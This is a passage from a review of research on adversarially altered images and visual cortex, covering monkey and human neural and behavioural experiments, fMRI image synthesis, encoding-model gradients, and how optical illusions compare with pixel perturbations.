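Yuan and colleagues tested the same altered pictures on neurons and on behaviour. They targeted the pattern of responses across 22 face-selective neurons, which is more relevant than the response at a single site. A program changed photographs of human faces until a model predicted a pattern resembling the monkey's average response to monkey faces. If later stages of processing use that pattern to tell the two kinds of face apart, the altered photographs should change what the animal reports.

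In the first version of the study, the researchers altered each of 40 human faces with perturbations of ten sizes, up to a mean squared error of 100 (an L2 distance of about 15 for a colour image). They trained a classifier to tell unaltered human faces from monkey faces using the recorded neural activity, then applied it to the altered faces. At the largest size, it labelled 32% of them "monkey" in the animal whose neurons the model imitated, and 35% and 38% in two others. In the first animal, the figure was 3% for the same amount of random noise, 0% for a perturbation computed on the network alone, and 7% for a faint monkey face added on top. Another classifier still labelled 98% of the altered pictures as faces, so the change hadn't just made them unrecognisable.

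Two other monkeys had learned to touch one button for human faces and another for monkey faces. They saw each picture for a second and chose "monkey" for 56% and 46% of the altered human faces, compared with 5% and 6% of the unaltered ones. People chose "monkey" for 24% of the altered human faces and no more than 6% of the control pictures, but only four people saw each perturbation size.

A monkey that guessed on every altered face would choose "monkey" half the time, about as often as these two did. The results varied widely from picture to picture, which is evidence against pure guessing, although with one to eight trials per picture some of that variation is chance. The reverse conversion gives slight evidence against another explanation, that the monkeys pressed "monkey" whenever a face looked odd. One of them called 22% of altered monkey faces human, compared with 8% and 11% for two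 kinds of control picture. Pressing "monkey" for odd faces would have led to fewer such errors on the altered faces than on the controls.

A perturbation aimed at a category's neural pattern changed the monkeys' choices at least as much as one would expect from the recorded neurons. But the choices and the neural recordings came from different monkeys, so nobody knows whether the faces that fooled the two trained monkeys also shifted their IT activity.

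### When simple blending works best

A revised version, *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, tested more methods and much larger changes, with mean squared errors from 200 to 800. It contains recordings from two monkeys and reports from people, but no data on monkey behaviour. The researchers turned human faces into monkey faces, monkey faces into human faces, and patterns of noise into human faces.

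They compared the neural model with several alternatives. The simplest was to blend the picture with the most similar of 250 pictures from the target category, sometimes after rotating or rescaling that picture to align the two. Another was CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate one kind of picture into another. The table gives the most successful method for each conversion, with results at the largest size.

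| Conversion | Best on monkey neurons | Best on people | Mean squared error at which people chose the target half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face → monkey face | CycleGAN, 21% (neural model 19%) | Neural model, 64% | 750 |
| Monkey face → human face | Blend, 69%, but not interpretable | Blend, 77% | 550 |
| Noise → human face | Blend, 91% (neural model 81%) | Blend, 94% | 70 (extrapolated) |

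Blending did best in two of the three directions, which makes these pictures look much less adversarial. At the largest size, a blend takes a noise pattern about two-thirds of the way to a photograph of a face, so someone who answers "face" is right. People are also quick to see faces in meaningless patterns, and the instructions had told participants to look for faces. A monkey face blended with a human one is the sort of in-between picture that Wichmann and Geirhos exclude, because it plainly contains some of each.

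Guo and colleagues also object to the size of the changes. For colour images, the changes range from about 21 to 43 in L2 distance, which they consider clearly visible throughout. They argue that anyone allowed changes larger than 20 can fool people by pasting in a target object, without a model of the brain. Yuan and colleagues describe the smallest change as barely perceptible, but most successes in the two conversions between faces needed much larger changes.

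Turning human faces into monkey faces is therefore the most informative conversion. Here the neural model's pictures convinced people significantly more often than blends did, so its changes were more effective than adding parts of a real monkey face. Oddly, these pictures succeeded more than three times as often with people as with the classifier reading the monkeys' neurons, although they were designed to change neurons. Aligned blends, at 16%, did nearly as well as the model's pictures with the classifier.

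The 69% for monkey faces turned into human faces is hard to interpret because the classifier also labelled many degraded monkey faces "human". People rarely made that mistake, and even with blurring, the control that misled them most, they made it only 31% of the time. A classifier that separates clean faces almost perfectly can evidently still misclassify the neural activity evoked by images that people usually recognise correctly, so a change in its output is weak evidence of a change in perception.

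Perturbations computed on 14 ordinary networks hardly affected the neurons or people, even at the largest size. The networks changed their answers half the time at mean squared errors of 2.1 and 4.3 for the two conversions between faces, while people needed errors over 100 times as large. Mean squared error grows with the square of L2 distance, so people needed an L2 distance about 11 to 19 times as large.

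Pictures that produced misleading responses in the monkeys' neurons also tended to fool people. Across individual pictures, the correlation was about as high as it could be given the differences between observers. This doesn't show that the neurons caused the reports, because a picture with a clearly visible human face should affect both the neurons and the reports, and it also changes activity in every earlier visual area.

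The two versions of the study are difficult to reconcile. In the first, the neural model succeeded on 32 to 38% of human faces at a mean squared error of 100, while in the second it succeeded on 19% at 800. The model's predictions correlated with recorded responses at 0.70 in the first version and 0.40 in the second. The second version also used a stronger control, blending towards the closest monkey face instead of adding a random one. The monkeys' choices are the most direct evidence that a neural model can change an animal's judgement, but they appear only in the first version, so they should carry less weight than their percentages suggest.

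### Many neural states for one percept

Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many states of IT may correspond to the same percept, a property they call degeneracy. This would explain why their altered pictures could look nearly unchanged even though the neurons' activity had changed so much.

Suppose a viewer sees a dog whenever neuron A fires more than neuron B. An ordinary photograph of a dog makes A fire 60 times per second and B 40 times. A perturbation raises both rates by 30, to 90 and 70. The difference is still 20, so the viewer still sees a dog, even though both neurons fire much faster. But another brain area might respond to the sum of the two rates, which has risen from 100 to 160.

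So degeneracy would protect perception, but changes in IT activity might still affect other brain areas. IT sends signals directly to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions, and to the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions. If those areas use IT activity differently from the processes that determine what people see, a picture could alter their activity without looking any different. Gaziv and colleagues hope that this could lead to treatments, but they call the idea speculative. An unwanted influence of this kind would also be hard to notice. Gaziv and colleagues didn't record from either area, so there is no evidence yet that the altered activity reaches them.

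Degeneracy allows some of IT's activity to change without changing what is seen. How much can change depends on how much of that activity perception uses. Telling dogs from cats may need only one direction out of 1,000 or more, and most other changes would then not affect the answer. But people also see the dog's pose, its colour and where it is looking. Each additional feature a viewer can notice depends on another direction, which leaves less activity that could change without the viewer noticing.

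The evidence for degeneracy also has a gap, because the neurons whose responses changed were in monkeys, while the observers who found the pictures unchanged were people. A perturbation fitted to one monkey's neurons may have less effect on a human brain, in which case nobody has observed two neural states with the same percept. The detection test by Guo and colleagues has the same gap, since it also used human observers. One commenter in the GreaterWrong thread suspected that the altered dog pictures would work only on the monkey whose neurons the program had targeted. The first study by Yuan and colleagues suggests that this is partly wrong, since its pictures also affected other monkeys and, less strongly, people.

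The same study also hints that one picture can lead to different judgements. For a month, a monkey received rewards for labelling altered faces by their original category. Its error rate on new altered human faces fell from 48% to 10%, so the pictures must have retained information that distinguished them from real monkey faces. The monkey's neurons may have come to respond differently, or later stages of processing may have learned to make better use of the same activity. Recording from IT before and after training could have separated these explanations.

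### An experiment that would settle it

Guo and colleagues suggest refining perturbations over several rounds based on an observer's answers, as they did with neural responses. This would measure how robust perception is, but it wouldn't link a change in perception to a change in particular neurons. Showing that link would require recording from IT while the same monkey reports what it sees.

The monkey could learn to sort clear photographs into several categories, with an extra button for "none of these" so that confusion doesn't count as a change of category. The researchers would estimate from the recordings which direction of neural activity separates, say, dogs from cats. They would then compute two perturbations of each dog photograph with the same L2 size and the same total effect on the recorded sites. One would push the activity towards the pattern for cats, and the other would push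 it in a direction that doesn't change the estimated readout.

If only the push towards cats makes the monkey answer "cat", perception depends on the readout and is unaffected by other changes, as degeneracy predicts. If neither push changes the answer, something may be correcting the error, or the recorded sites may be too few to represent what the brain uses. The second possibility is a serious concern with ten sites, so a negative result would need many more sites to be convincing. Showing the pictures for 100 milliseconds in some trials and one second in others would test whether a longer look corrects the mistake. Separate trials in which the monkey reports whether two pictures differ would test whether it notices the change.

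Even after a positive result, the recorded neurons might not have caused the monkey's answer, because a perturbed picture reaches all of visual cortex. The researchers could check this by suppressing the targeted neurons with light or a drug while the monkey looks at the perturbed picture of the dog. If the monkey's answer returned to "dog", and the same suppression did not change its answers to ordinary photographs, those neurons would have been responsible for the mistake.

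## Control of human brain regions measured with scanners

Surgeons place electrodes inside human brains only for medical reasons, so recordings like those from monkeys exist for just a few patients. Most researchers who test computed images on people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) instead. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, blood vessels bring that patch more oxygen-rich blood over the next few seconds, and the scanner measures the resulting magnetic change rather than the neurons' spikes.

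The scanner gives one value for each voxel, a small block of tissue containing many thousands of neurons. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023) used voxels of 2.25 by 2.25 by 3 millimetres, with a new reading every 1.45 seconds. If a picture excites half the neurons in a voxel and quiets the other half, the reading may hardly change. A scanner would probably not detect the patterns that Gaziv and colleagues imposed on ten sites in a monkey's brain.

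"Control" in these studies means raising or lowering the average response of a region, usually about a centimetre across. The slow scanner signal would make it difficult to run a search guided by live responses, as Ponce and colleagues did with monkey neurons. The researchers instead compute or select all the pictures beforehand, then scan people to test their predictions.

### Selected photographs and generated ones

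Gu and colleagues started with the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of brain scans from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They fitted an encoding model to each person, using features from AlexNet, and averaged the eight models' predictions to get a group model. They targeted three regions of visual cortex: FFA1, which responds strongly to faces; EBA, which responds to bodies; and VWFA1, which responds to written words.

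For each region, a program searched 72,000 photographs for the 40 with the highest predicted response and the 40 with a predicted response closest to average. A version of the image generator BigGAN then produced 40 synthetic pictures of each kind. Six new people viewed all 480 pictures in the scanner, for two seconds each, and pressed a button whenever a picture repeated.

In all three regions, pictures predicted to evoke the strongest responses did evoke reliably higher responses than those predicted to evoke average ones, whether they were photographs or synthetic. But the synthetic pictures had no reliable advantage over the best photographs in FFA1 or EBA, and they did worse in VWFA1. For that region, the generator produced speedometers, bottles and watches with illegible lettering, while the selected photographs included readable road signs.

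This was a real test of the group model, because the model had no data from the six people. It was also an easy test, because neuroscientists already knew that faces activate FFA1 and the experiment did not compare the model's choices with hand-picked faces. The pictures chosen for FFA1 generally raised activity in the other face regions too, which the program was not set up to prevent.

### Fitting the model to one person

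Gu and colleagues then used each participant's scans to build a personal model, a weighted sum of the eight original ones. In a second session, each participant saw pictures optimised for their own FFA1, pictures optimised for other participants, and pictures from the group model. The table gives the differences for synthetic pictures in normalised units and lists the face regions from the back of the brain to the front. An asterisk marks differences that remained reliable after correction for multiple tests.

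| Region | Own pictures minus group pictures | Own pictures minus other people's |
|---|---|---|
| OFA | −0.016 | 0.019 |
| FFA1 (the target) | −0.002 | 0.074 |
| FFA2 | 0.076 | 0.112* |
| Medial temporal face area | 0.214* | 0.179* |
| Anterior temporal face area | 0.122 | 0.134* |

The personal model did no better than the group model in the region that the program was trying to drive, but it did do better in untargeted regions further forward in the brain. With photographs, the only reliable difference favoured the group model, whose choices evoked the stronger response in one region.

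Gu and colleagues suggest that people's brains respond alike to the general layout of a face but differ more at later stages, such as recognising who it is. That may be right, although their test for a steady increase from back to front was inconclusive (p about 0.10). The personal models were also trained on little data, about 2% as much as the original eight, all of it from pictures selected for three regions. So the experiment provides no good evidence that personalisation helps in FFA1, but doesn't rule it out.

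### One region more than another

A picture that excites the whole visual system would increase the response of any visual region a researcher measured. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, checked for this by making pictures for five regions and measuring every region's response to all of them. Their encoding model used about 78,000 features from many layers of Inception V3, an ordinary image classifier, and was fitted to scans of people watching film clips. To make the pictures, a program started from random noise and followed the model's gradient for 2,500 steps, as Bashivan and colleagues had done for V4 in monkeys.

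In both people scanned, four of the five regions responded most to the pictures made for them. The difference was statistically reliable in three regions for one person and only in the face region for the other. The researchers then made pictures using the average prediction for four people and showed them to four different people. The face region, the body region and V3, an early visual area, all responded reliably more to the pictures made for them. This is a weaker standard than the one-hot test in monkeys, where the goal was also to keep activity at the other sites low.

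In *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain*, Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025) synthesised pictures to find out which layer of a network corresponds to which part of the brain, rather than to raise any region's activity. Photographs are poorly suited to matching layers with brain regions because neighbouring layers process them in much the same way.

Their method compares similarities. For 16 pictures there are 120 pairs, and each layer $l$ of the network gives a list $R_l$ of how similar its responses are for every pair. The program changed the pixels of all 16 pictures together to reduce

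$$\sum_{l\neq m}\operatorname{corr}(R_l,R_m)^2,$$

so that two pictures which one layer treats as similar need not be similar to the next layer. The sum covered 12 layers of GoogLeNet. Thirty people then saw each picture up to 40 times in the scanner, and the researchers looked for places in the brain whose own list of similarities matched that of a single layer. Most layers matched a limited area of cortex, and these areas overlapped less than the ones obtained with photographs.

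Peng and colleagues also found a statistical correction that does about as well with existing scans of natural pictures. It tests a layer only on the part of the brain's similarities that the other 11 layers cannot explain.

### The amygdala, in a model and in people

Gaziv and colleagues hoped that altered pictures might one day influence the amygdala, which receives signals from IT cortex. Two other studies from 2025 computed pictures meant to influence the amygdala, but only one showed them to people.

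Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, used existing scans of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer*. They fitted encoding models to the amygdala's responses, then synthesised pictures to raise the responses the models predicted for each of its four parts. For three of the parts, the pictures made for that part raised its predicted response more than other pictures did. The participants saw only the film, so the responses to the pictures were all predictions.

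The predictions were also weak. The correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged 0.046 in the amygdala, compared with 0.217 in early visual cortex. Squaring 0.046 gives the share of the amygdala's variation that the model explained, about 0.2%. Some of the remaining variation is measurement noise, and some presumably reflects the film's sound and story, which the model did not use. Even so, complete control over this model would be weak evidence of control over an amygdala.

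In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used a program that searches the internal codes of a model linking pictures and text for one with a high or low predicted brain response. A separate generator then turns that code into a picture. They took 65 photographs with a predicted amygdala response near zero and made two new pictures from each, one to raise the response and one to lower it. They scanned six new participants as they viewed these pictures, the 65 starting photographs, the 65 photographs with the highest predictions and the 65 with the lowest. Each picture appeared twice.

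The pictures generated to raise the response did raise it compared with their starting photographs (p < 0.001). Those generated to lower it had a lower average response, but the difference was not reliable (p = 0.088). Neither set did better than the best existing photographs. As a rough estimate from the published statistics, differences between the five sets of pictures account for about a third of the variation in average response among the 325 pictures. These averages pool six people, so the effect would be much harder to see in one person looking once.

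The high set consisted mostly of faces with strong expressions, many of them smiling or showing teeth, and the low set of buildings and vehicles without people. A viewer could easily tell such a face from the neutral scene it replaced. The experiment therefore does not test the more worrying possibility raised by the monkey work, that a picture could be altered to change activity in the amygdala without looking any different.

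The pictures also affected regions outside the amygdala. Of 378 brain regions, 63 changed reliably in response to both the generated high pictures and the best photographs. The two sets had about the same effect on the amygdala but differed in their effects on 78 regions. The rest of the paper, which includes pictures tailored to individuals and pictures meant to raise one region while lowering another, uses a second encoding model to evaluate the pictures. That model wasn't used to make them, but it was trained on scans of the same eight people, so it could share some of the first model's errors.

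### Adversarial images in the scanner

None of these experiments limited how much an image could differ from a photograph. Two earlier studies scanned people's brains while they viewed images with small perturbations, but the perturbations were meant to change a neural network's label for the image, not a brain response.

In *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) scanned three people, including one author, as they viewed 40 photographs, versions of them perturbed so that AlexNet mislabelled them with over 99% confidence, and 40 noise-like fooling images that AlexNet labelled as the objects in the original photographs. In every visual area tested, the pattern of similarities among brain responses to the clean photographs was much closer to the pattern for the perturbed photographs than to the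 pattern for the fooling images.

This result is unsurprising for the brain, since a perturbed photograph is almost the same picture as the original. More surprisingly, AlexNet also represented the perturbed photographs as more like the originals than the fooling images were, except in its last two layers, where the order reversed. The study didn't include photographs with random noise of the same strength, so it can't show whether the brain distinguishes a computed perturbation from random noise.

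Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) added that comparison in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*. Fourteen people saw 48 pictures of faces and objects in four versions: clean, altered by each of two attacks that made a network label them "gibbon", and covered with random noise whose strength the researchers had matched by eye. For each picture, participants judged whether it belonged to the same broad class, animate or inanimate, as the one before. Their accuracy did not differ reliably between versions, at 97.5% for clean pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% for the two attacks, and 99.2% for random noise.

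Brain activity did seem to differ between the versions. In several visual areas, the similarities among responses to the attacked pictures resembled the network's similarities for clean pictures, while those for the clean and randomly noisy pictures did not. Han and colleagues conclude that early visual cortex may respond to adversarial noise in a special way, and that some later stage corrects for it before it reaches awareness.

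There are several reasons to doubt this. The similarities between brain responses to the clean pictures correlated slightly negatively with those for the other versions of the same pictures. Since all versions showed recognisably the same faces and objects, a sound measurement should have given a positive correlation, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. Each version of a picture appeared only twice, for 300 milliseconds, whereas Zhang and colleagues showed every image ten times for two seconds. Finding a reliable result for one version but not another also doesn't establish that the two results differ. And the resemblance appeared in the fusiform gyrus, a late visual area, as well as in early ones, which fits poorly with the idea of a later correction.

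In one of the adversarial attacks, most of the alteration was probably random. As described, the attack began with a random change of up to 48 levels per colour value and then took at most 20 computed steps of one level each. The behavioural test was also insensitive. A face pushed towards "gibbon" is still animate, and nobody could detect an influence of a few percentage points, like the one Veerabadran and colleagues found, in a task that people get right 97% of the time.

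### Perturbing the model of the brain

McNeal and Ratan Murty used small perturbations to change predicted brain responses, again working with the Natural Scenes Dataset. They built encoding models from 14 ordinary networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. The models predicted responses in the face region, the body region and the PPA, which responds to places, and all did so about equally well. The researchers then ran nearly two million attacks on the models. In each, they searched for the change to a photograph that would most raise or lower one voxel's predicted response.

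Most of these attacks used an L2 budget of 5, or a little over three levels per colour value in a 224 by 224 image. Pilot tests suggested that people couldn't see changes of that size. In a model built on one ordinary network, such a change moved the predicted response of the face region far outside its normal range, while shuffled noise of equal strength had almost no effect. The predictions of models built on adversarially trained networks barely changed under attack.

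A perturbation that worked on one ordinary model did little to the others. McNeal and Ratan Murty also compared the whole set of pixel changes to which each model was most sensitive, for 50 voxels per person and region. These sets were nearly unrelated across ordinary models. The models can't all be right about which changes matter most to the same voxels, so most of them must be wrong. The sets were more similar across adversarially trained models, but they still differed.

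The researchers fixed the size of the predicted effect and increased the perturbation until the adversarially trained models predicted that effect. The pictures then changed in ways that fit what neuroscientists know about each region. Raising the predicted response of the face region made things look more like faces, and raising that of the PPA turned people into background. Ordinary models reached the same predicted effect with changes that had no visible meaning.

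The comparison of appearances is slightly unfair, because the ordinary models' changes are too small to see and so can't look like a face. The claim that these models react too strongly also assumes that the brain doesn't react to invisible changes, which nobody has tested with a scanner. Guo and colleagues found that single sites in monkey IT do react to changes of this size, but that units in ordinary networks are about ten times more sensitive. A voxel averages over many thousands of neurons, so it may well react less than any one of them.

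McNeal and Ratan Murty didn't show the perturbed pictures to anyone in a scanner, and they describe them as predictions for future experiments.

### Accurate predictions and wrong slopes

Researchers score an encoding model by how well it predicts responses to photographs it hasn't seen. A perturbation depends on something else, the slope of the prediction when the pixels change slightly. A model can get the values right and the slopes badly wrong. Suppose that a region's true response to some property $x$ of a picture, running from 0 to 1, is $f(x)$, and that a model predicts $g(x)$:

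$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x).$$

The two functions never differ by more than 0.01, so the model would score almost perfectly on any test with photographs. But the slope of $f$ is always 1, while the slope of $g$ varies between −9 and 11. A program that follows the model's gradient upward in small steps will climb the nearest ripple, and about half the time this lowers $x$ and therefore the real response. Real models have such ripples in thousands of directions, and each network has its own, which would explain why the attacks transferred so poorly. Adversarial training flattens the ripples, because any ripple that a small perturbation can exploit raises the training loss.

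The ripples matter much less for large changes, since moving from 0.1 to 0.9 raises both functions by about 0.8. This is probably why ordinary networks were good enough for the scanner experiments that succeeded. Gu and colleagues chose among whole photographs or had a generator draw realistic ones. Shinkle and Lescroart altered their pictures at random during the optimisation, and such random changes tend to average out fine detail.

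Gu and colleagues report that control was better in people whose responses the group model predicted more accurately. But this link results partly from using the same pictures to measure both accuracy and control. A person whose brain responded more strongly to the "strongest" pictures than to the "average" ones would automatically score well on both.

*From Activation to Specificity* (2026) scores generated and edited pictures on "predicted fMRI", and discards every voxel whose predictions correlate below 0.2 with held-out scans. The model $g$ above would still pass this filter easily. To detect a model like $g$, researchers would have to scan people looking at an original picture and its edited copy, and check whether the response changed as much as the model predicted.

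## How optical illusions differ from pixel perturbations

Optical illusions are the obvious candidates for adversarial examples that work on humans, since they fooled people long before anyone attacked a neural network. A sceptic in an online discussion rejected the comparison, arguing that illusions exploit assumptions that vision depends on, such as those about lighting, depth and how shapes continue behind whatever covers them. The pixel patterns that fool networks, in the sceptic's view, would look like noise to a person, if they were visible at all. The sceptic also argued that a microscopic change in an object's texture never makes a person switch from a good guess about the object to a confident wrong one.

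The remark about noise is too strong, since several experiments have shown that people pick up some of the information in these patterns. The remark about confident mistakes fits the evidence better, because small perturbations computed on ordinary networks have only shifted people's weak preferences. But illusions and perturbations differ in several ways at once, and some of these are only differences of degree.

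### Comparing them one property at a time

Most optical illusions have no unaltered original, so the size of the change is undefined. The Müller-Lyer figure can be given one, a plain line. With two short fins at each end, the line looks longer when the fins splay outwards than when they fold back like arrowheads. Suppose the plain line is black on a white image of 224 by 224 pixels, and each fin is 20 pixels long and 2 wide. Adding four fins changes 160 pixels, an L2 distance of about 22, which would fit within the main budget of 30 in the nine-way task of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. Total size therefore doesn't separate illusions from perturbations. Visibility separates them better, because the fins turn white pixels black and the illusion works even though viewers can easily see them.

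Illusions concern physical properties that an instrument can measure, such as length, brightness, position or motion. If a ruler shows that two lines are the same length, people who report a difference are wrong. No instrument can settle in the same way which object an altered photograph shows. Illusions are therefore clearer cases of human error than almost any result with perturbations, but they don't make people mistake one object for another.

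Knowing about an illusion rarely removes it. A viewer who has measured two lines and found them equal still sees one as longer. The experiments on people described so far didn't test whether a perturbation keeps its effect once someone has explained it to the viewer. In the first study by Yuan and colleagues, though, a monkey learned over a month of rewards to label most altered faces correctly.

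Long viewing distinguishes illusions from pixel perturbations less clearly. Perturbations from an adversarially trained network still disrupted recognition at a viewing time of 800 milliseconds, while some illusions are easily broken. The rotating snakes illusion is a static pattern of coloured rings that seem to turn, but the motion stops when the viewer focuses on a single spot, according to Discover.

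Illusions also don't work on everyone. Discover cites a 2026 study in which everyone in a group with an average age of about 23 saw the snakes move, compared with 16% of a group with an average age of 74. Wiyatno and colleagues mention the photograph of a dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold, perhaps because they assume different lighting. They also mention a theory that the Müller-Lyer figure works on people who grew up among right angles. If so, its effect should also vary between populations. Perturbation results vary too, but they are mostly averages over people and pictures, so it is hard to say whether they vary more than responses to illusions.

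An optical illusion has a simple recipe. Adding fins to the ends of a line, for example, changes how long the line looks, whatever its actual length, but can't make a photograph of bananas look like a crocodile. A pixel perturbation usually has to be computed anew for each photograph, but the same program can take any photograph as input.

Finally, artists made most known illusions by hand, whereas people find perturbations through optimisation. This difference has more to do with history than with vision, and it is already changing. According to Discover, a team has used AI to build a database of illusions much larger than any before it.

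### Four familiar cases

Four well-known pictures, including the Müller-Lyer figure, show how these properties combine. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of a checkerboard are the same grey on the page, but the one that appears to lie in a cylinder's shadow looks much lighter. The duck-rabbit is a single drawing that can be seen as either animal. A hybrid image combines the coarse shading of one photograph with the fine detail of another, so viewers see one object up close and the other from across the room.

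| Picture | What viewers report | Is the report wrong? | Does the reported object change? | Can it start from any photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer | Equal lines look unequal | Yes | No | No |
| Checker-shadow | Equal greys look different | Yes, about the page | No | No |
| Duck-rabbit | A duck or a rabbit | No | Yes | No |
| Hybrid image | One object near, another far | No | Yes | Roughly, if the two photographs line up |

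An adversarial example for people would have to make them report the wrong category, and none of the four illusions does this. The Müller-Lyer figure and the checker-shadow cause errors in judging length and brightness, but people still recognize the lines and squares. The duck-rabbit and the hybrid image change the category people report, but both answers are reasonable because both objects are in the image. Wichmann and Geirhos count hybrid images as ambiguous for this reason.

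The hybrid image comes closest to a pixel perturbation in one respect, because its maker can choose both the starting photograph and the object to add. The maker openly combines two pictures, however. Not every combination works, since simple blends failed in the nine-way task.

In the checker-shadow illusion, viewers correctly see that the picture shows a light square lying in shadow, but they misjudge the colour of the ink on the page. Vision estimates the colour of a surface by allowing for the shadow, which is useful to someone looking at a real board. The error appears only when someone asks about the ink.

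### A difference in kind, or a shared cause?

Illusions usually involve a mismatch between perception and reality, although researchers dispute the exact definition. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that an adversarial example for people, if someone found one, might therefore count as a new type of illusion. But they argue that no known illusion is an adversarial example, because each depends on a very particular arrangement. The Kanizsa triangle, in which viewers see a triangle that isn't drawn, needs its surrounding shapes in the right places. The Necker cube, a wire-frame box that seems to flip between two orientations, needs a particular viewing angle.

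Wiyatno and colleagues disagree and write that the idea of an adversarial example is far older than machine learning. In their account, perturbations make an input less like those a network normally receives, and illusions do the same to what people see. Both exploit processing that normally makes perception more accurate. The forum sceptic described illusions in nearly the same way, as exploiting useful assumptions, so the disagreement is mainly about perturbations.

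These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Wichmann and Geirhos classify stimuli by what they can do, while Wiyatno and colleagues classify them by why they work. Even if illusions and adversarial perturbations had the same causes, a Müller-Lyer figure could not be used to get a picture of bananas recognized as a crocodile.

Distance from normal input can't explain every illusion, because a checkerboard partly in shadow is an ordinary sight. A more convincing argument for a shared cause would identify one computation and show that an illusion and a perturbation both disrupt it. This requires a system that has the illusion and that researchers can attack with gradients, so the argument depends on whether networks have human illusions at all.

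### Rotating snakes in a network

The best-known positive result comes from Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*. They used PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. Each layer predicts its input and passes on only the error. This design is based on predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and uses the errors to improve its predictions.

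The researchers trained PredNet on about 530,000 frames from cap-mounted cameras that people wore during a day at Disney World. They then gave it 20 identical copies of the rotating snakes image, had it predict the next frames, and measured the motion between those predictions. After about 400,000 training frames, the predicted rings turned in the direction that people report. This held for every ring in a four-ring picture, where some turned clockwise and others anticlockwise. Similar pictures that look still to people produced almost no rotation. The predicted motion was slight, so the researchers drew the arrows representing it 60 times longer to make them visible in print.

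According to Discover, PredNet couldn't stop the snakes' apparent motion by focusing on one spot, as people can. The network has no gaze to direct and processes the whole picture at the same resolution. This difference suggests that the motion it predicts may have a different cause from the motion people see. Susana Martínez-Conde, a neuroscientist who studies the illusion, told the magazine that the illusion works only when the eyes move, but PredNet predicted motion from 20 identical frames, with nothing to imitate an eye movement.

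Martínez-Conde's account is one of several. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) describes a model that predicts illusory motion both after an eye movement and when the pattern appears in front of a steady eye. Even on that account, matching the direction of the motion isn't enough to show that a network produces it the way people do.

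The result also depends on the particular network. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) first replicated it in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*. But according to Rosario, Cheng and colleagues' (2025) summary of that work, the effect was not robust across different trained copies of PredNet and didn't consistently match evidence from human observers and neural recordings. *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*, a note published with the network's weights, explains that the original training video repeated frames by mistake and supplies a model trained on a corrected version.

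However, in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images using predictive deep neural networks*, Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) tested such networks on 1,500 images, including ordinary photographs, paintings and many motion illusions. They report that the networks clearly separated a group of illusions from the other images. So the original result wasn't limited to one picture, though both studies came from the same research group.

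In *Rotating Snakes Illusion Reveals Limitations of Visual-Motion Models in Explaining Human Vision*, Rosario and colleagues tested seven other models, all of which estimate how each part of an image moves. The researchers presented the illusion as a series of identical frames, as a pattern that appeared suddenly, and as a pattern that jumped slightly, as the image on the retina does during a tiny eye movement. No model produced the continuous rotation that people see. The best one, Dual, predicted partial rotation in the right direction for the grey version but in the wrong direction for the blue and yellow one.

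Another of the seven networks had already reproduced reverse-phi, a motion illusion described below, but it failed to reproduce the Rotating Snakes illusion. A network's success on one human illusion is therefore a poor predictor of its success on another.

### An illusion without any change to the picture

Kohitij Kar's laboratory at York University tested an illusion that does not change the picture. After someone watches stripes drift to the right for a while, a stationary object seems to lie slightly too far to the left. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) looked for this shift in people, in monkeys' IT cortex and in artificial networks in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*. The study has appeared in *Current Biology*, according to Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026).

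Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes for 30 seconds, with 3-second top-ups later. They then saw an object in a natural-looking scene for 100 milliseconds and clicked where its centre had been. Their clicks shifted left by an average of 0.20 degrees after rightward stripes and right by 0.13 degrees after leftward stripes. The pictures were about 8 degrees wide, so the larger shift was about a fortieth of the width. The clicks' vertical position didn't change reliably.

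For the monkeys, the researchers fitted a linear decoder to estimate an object's position from IT activity recorded when no stripes preceded the object. They applied the same decoder to activity recorded after three seconds of stripes. The decoded position moved 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward stripes and 0.14 degrees to the right after leftward stripes, but the second shift was not statistically reliable (p = 0.33). Neuroscience News describes a match between people and monkeys without mentioning that only one direction gave a reliable result. The monkeys also gave no reports of what they saw, so the study compares human judgements with neural activity in a different species.

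In an older experiment, Sundberg, Fallah and Reynolds found a similar shift one stage earlier, in V4, while monkeys watched a moving sequence that contained a flashed element. The V4 activity for the flash shifted along the path of motion by about as much as people misjudge the flash's position. When the flash ended the sequence, people misjudged its position less but the V4 shift stayed the same, so a neural signal can evidently resemble the illusion without determining its size.

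The networks showed almost no effect. For an ordinary image classifier this follows from the design, since it has no memory of the stripes and the picture is identical before and after them. The researchers therefore made the units in five such networks respond more weakly over time, as IT neurons do during prolonged exposure to stripes. The difference between the two directions was still under 0.002 degrees, compared with 0.33 degrees in people and 0.84 in IT. A network with feedback connections did no better.

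SlowFast, a network trained to recognise actions in videos, is the most interesting failure. Its difference was 0.019 degrees, about a seventeenth of the human one. The reported variation across pictures suggests that this shift was consistent and in the human direction. A conference abstract by Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2024), *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models*, had reported that SlowFast showed a bias similar to that in IT. The 2026 paper doesn't explain the change, so the claim that video networks lack this illusion needs an independent test.

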